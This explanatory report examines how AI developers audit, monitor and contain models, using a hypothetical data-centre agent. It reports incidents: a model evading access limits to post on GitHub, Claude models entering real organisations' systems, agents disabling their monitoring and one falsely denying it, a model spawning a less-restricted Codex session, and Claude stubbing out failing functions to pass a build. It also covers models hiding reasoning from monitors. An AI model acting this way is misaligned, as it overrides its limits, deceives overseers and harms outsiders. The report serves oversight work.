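One such program is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript code. People download it over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Anthropic owns Bun and employs its creator, Jarred Sumner. He read much of the new code, but it now has about 780,000 lines. At 300 lines an afternoon, reading it all would take 2,600 afternoons, or about ten working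 years.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make almost 1.4 million comparisons on Linux. People had built these tests for the old version, so Claude could not choose easier ones, and Sumner confirmed that the tests really ran. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the change was wrong. After the new code replaced the old, the team added 11 rounds of AI security review. It also ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read files, on 100 billion generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

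The translation still broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed. In one case, Claude had put a necessary step inside a type of check that Rust removes from the released version, so the step ran for developers but not for users. An overseer should therefore test the exact file that will run. Claude Code has used the new Bun since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found a matching version number in his own copy.

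This is good evidence that AI can reproduce the behaviour of a very large program, but the tests checked outcomes almost exclusively. Such tests would not show whether the data centre's scheduler follows its owners' rules, and a new scheduler has no older version to compare it with. In one episode, though, reviewers did enforce a rule about how the work was done. When Sumner asked for all of Bun's components to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner had to notice this before he could tell the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem then stopped within hours.

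AI also does part of the research that leads to new models. In September, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. People still make the main decisions about what to train, so the audits below mostly test models made by people with AI assistance.

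### What developers check before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages between training and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In the table, *alignment* means the model itself behaves as its developers intend, and *classifiers* are tools that recognise and block dangerous requests or actions.

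| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | On isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | With the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | With outside users and their tasks | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains the first row. It reports that OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. OpenAI therefore limits what its own models can reach, as the data-centre owners could do for the control network. This is harder at the second stage, because a model needs wide access to be useful to staff.

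Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. It also replays records of earlier work by its coding agent, Codex, to see what the new model would do in the same situations. Records of real work should look less like a test than invented scenarios do, but they cover only situations that an earlier model has met. Separate tests measure whether monitors can detect misbehaviour, for instance from the model's written statements that it intends to cheat. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, examines the alerts from staff use and has outsiders test the most capable models. The reviews sometimes delay a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet the standards.

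OpenAI wants to go further and require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any reinforcement learning run, in which a frontier model is rewarded for successful attempts. A safety case for the data-centre agent might be that it cannot break rule (a), the ban on contacting outside machines, because its network connection is blocked, a monitor watches that block, and a team has tried to get past both. A critic could then attack each step separately. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

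Anthropic has an automated auditor hold thousands of conversations with a model before release and publishes the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety. These audits have found faults, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two that earlier system cards had described. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model finds reasons to accept a conclusion because it is convenient. The other is a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

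Developers also test what a model can do. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, concludes that with the right tools and access, OpenAI's model Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore requires stronger safeguards for it. Such a test shows how much damage a model could do if it broke a rule, but not whether it would break one.

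### A failure that the tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During a benchmark, it had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own rules called for posting them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past the limits on its outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at such limits.

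This is very close to a breach of rule (a), and OpenAI could not undo it. Staff closed the public post quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries drew on it.

OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed this kind of behaviour. They suited models that work for shorter periods, and the new model had more time to forget an instruction or look for a way round it. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such failures, so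 the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. By September Anthropic had found a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

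These models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released versions, as is usual in such tests. The incidents show how the models acted with few restrictions, which is what an overseer wants to know about the data-centre agent. The versions customers use might have acted differently.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the access was deliberate, a misconfiguration does not explain these actions. If the runs were independent and the true rate was 9 in 43, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing this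 behaviour at least once.

The other incidents look far rarer. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three involved six runs out of 141,006, which is about one in 23,500. But this is not a failure rate, because the total includes every run in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. An overseer would need to know how often a model breaks a rule when it has both the opportunity and a reason.

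Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same kind of test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, the results are weak evidence of how those models would act in ordinary use.

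Test awareness can also make a model behave worse in an audit than it would in real use. A model may act recklessly because it treats its situation as a test in which nothing it does is real. If the agent recognises the trial, either a good or a bad result could therefore mislead the data-centre owners.

### Did earlier audits foresee the incidents?

OpenAI has published further cases of its own. 日本時事新聞 reports that in one, a model in training took data from a government statistics site and used cryptocurrency meant for testing, both without authorisation.

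In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied it. Such a denial in the data centre would break rule (c), the ban on misleading the operators. OpenAI suggested the agents may have been harmlessly over-persistent but said it had no satisfying explanation.

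| Incident | Had an earlier audit foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model posts results publicly | No, existing tests had missed this behaviour |
| Claude models enter real systems during tests | In general terms: system cards had described the underlying faults |
| Claude Mythos 5 affects real people in the UK test | In general terms, as above |
| OpenAI's model takes data from a government site | Unclear |
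| OpenAI's agents weaken their monitoring | Unclear |

Anthropic's audits did find relevant faults, which counts in their favour. But an overseer can't do much with a finding that a model "sometimes takes harmful actions for a narrow task" unless the audit also estimates how often and in which situations. The warning also didn't prevent the incidents, partly because the testers believed that isolation would make such behaviour harmless. They should have treated the known fault as a reason to check the isolation more carefully.

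Release audits also miss models that nobody plans to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the OpenAI model that did most of the damage when agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to publish. If the creator tries out draft versions of the agent in the data centre before submitting one for approval, an audit of the submitted version could miss those drafts too, so the owners would have to isolate them as well.

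Developers took anywhere from minutes to months to discover incidents. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January 2026, and the company identified it in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

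Its current system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have cut most of the two and a half hours, but not the first 15 minutes. Even a quick halt would come after rule (a) had been broken.

### Helpers without their creator's limits

Few published cases show an AI-made helper, program or model escaping a constraint that bound its creator. The closest is from OpenAI's replay of the long-running model. To use a command-line tool, the model started a second Codex session inside its own, with an option that loosens the usual limits on what Codex may do. It could have used the tool without that option. The new monitor missed this, and OpenAI classed the incident as low severity. OpenAI does not report that the second session did any harm, or that the first was trying to escape a rule. Still, rule (d) forbids needlessly handing work to a less restricted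 system, as the model did here.

The developer's account of several thousand sub-agents that forgot their instructions and deleted a home directory may be another case, but it rests on a single quotation. Sumner's project gives more detail about how people pass on constraints. Early on, copies of Claude disrupted each other's work by running commands that hid or discarded unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude write a ban on those commands into the instructions for every copy, and the work then went ahead. Later, some tests used so much memory and processing power that he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system limit both. The machine still ran out of disk space, which those limits did not cover, and crashed several times.

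Anthropic's second search for incidents, the largest published search to include sub-agent logs, covered about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that sub-agents at Anthropic seldom break into outside systems. But the software would have discarded the transcript of a sub-agent that misled its users without leaving any sign of internet access, and the search did not compare each sub-agent's limits with those of the agent that started it.

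Companies mostly report what an agent did and seldom report which rules its helpers or programs had inherited, so the small number of cases is weak evidence that constraints usually carry over. Data-centre owners could collect this information from the start by requiring a record of every program an agent launches and each one's permissions.

### Written reasoning and white-box tools

A model's written reasoning is often the easiest evidence to use. When OpenAI's long-running model tried to get round a control in another task, it wrote openly about the attempt in its reasoning and in its messages to the user. An overseer could have understood what the model was doing from that text, without white-box access.

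Models' visible reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In another test, the institute told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated environments, and recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. These results measure what models can do on request, so they don't show how often a model would hide its reasoning unprompted. The institute also concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

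The trend may continue as models improve. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If that holds, overseers may have less reasoning to read with each stronger base model, whatever the developer does later.

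White-box tools could in principle make up for this, because they don't depend on what a model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, changed its priorities in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explains that fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now bases monitors that it runs on models in use on tools that do this.

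Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has full access to its own models and one of the largest teams working on the problem, so the data-centre owners would be unlikely to do better with an agent that another AI had trained. A white-box monitor could help them catch some violations that the agent's written reasoning leaves out. But even if the monitor raised no alarm, they would still need the network block for rule (a), and they would have no comparable barrier for rule (c).
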